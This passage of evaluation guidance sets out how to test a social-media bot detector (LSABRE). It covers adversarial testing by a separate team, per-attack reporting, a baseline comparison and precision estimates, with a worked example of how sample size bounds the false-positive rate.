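6. **Let someone attack the defence.** Give a separate team the full design, a working copy and a fixed budget. Count only altered accounts that still do their job, such as carrying a link that people click.
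7. **Report every outcome.** For each attack, give the shares of bots caught, passed as human and left without a verdict, and the same shares for people. Put the worst attack first and the average after it.
8. **Compare with something simple.** Set the best single model to the same FPR as the new system and see which one catches more bots.
9. **Work out the precision.** Use several realistic shares of bots, and estimate how many cases the reviewers would receive.

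The final test also needs far more human accounts than the published tests had. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5 of 1,000 human accounts. The measured FPR is 0.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 1.2%. If 5% of accounts were bots and the detector had LSABRE's TPR, precision would be about 96% at the low end of that range and 79% at the high end. With 10,000 human accounts and 50 false alarms, the range narrows to roughly 0.4–0.7%, which is narrow enough for a platform to judge whether it could act on the verdicts.
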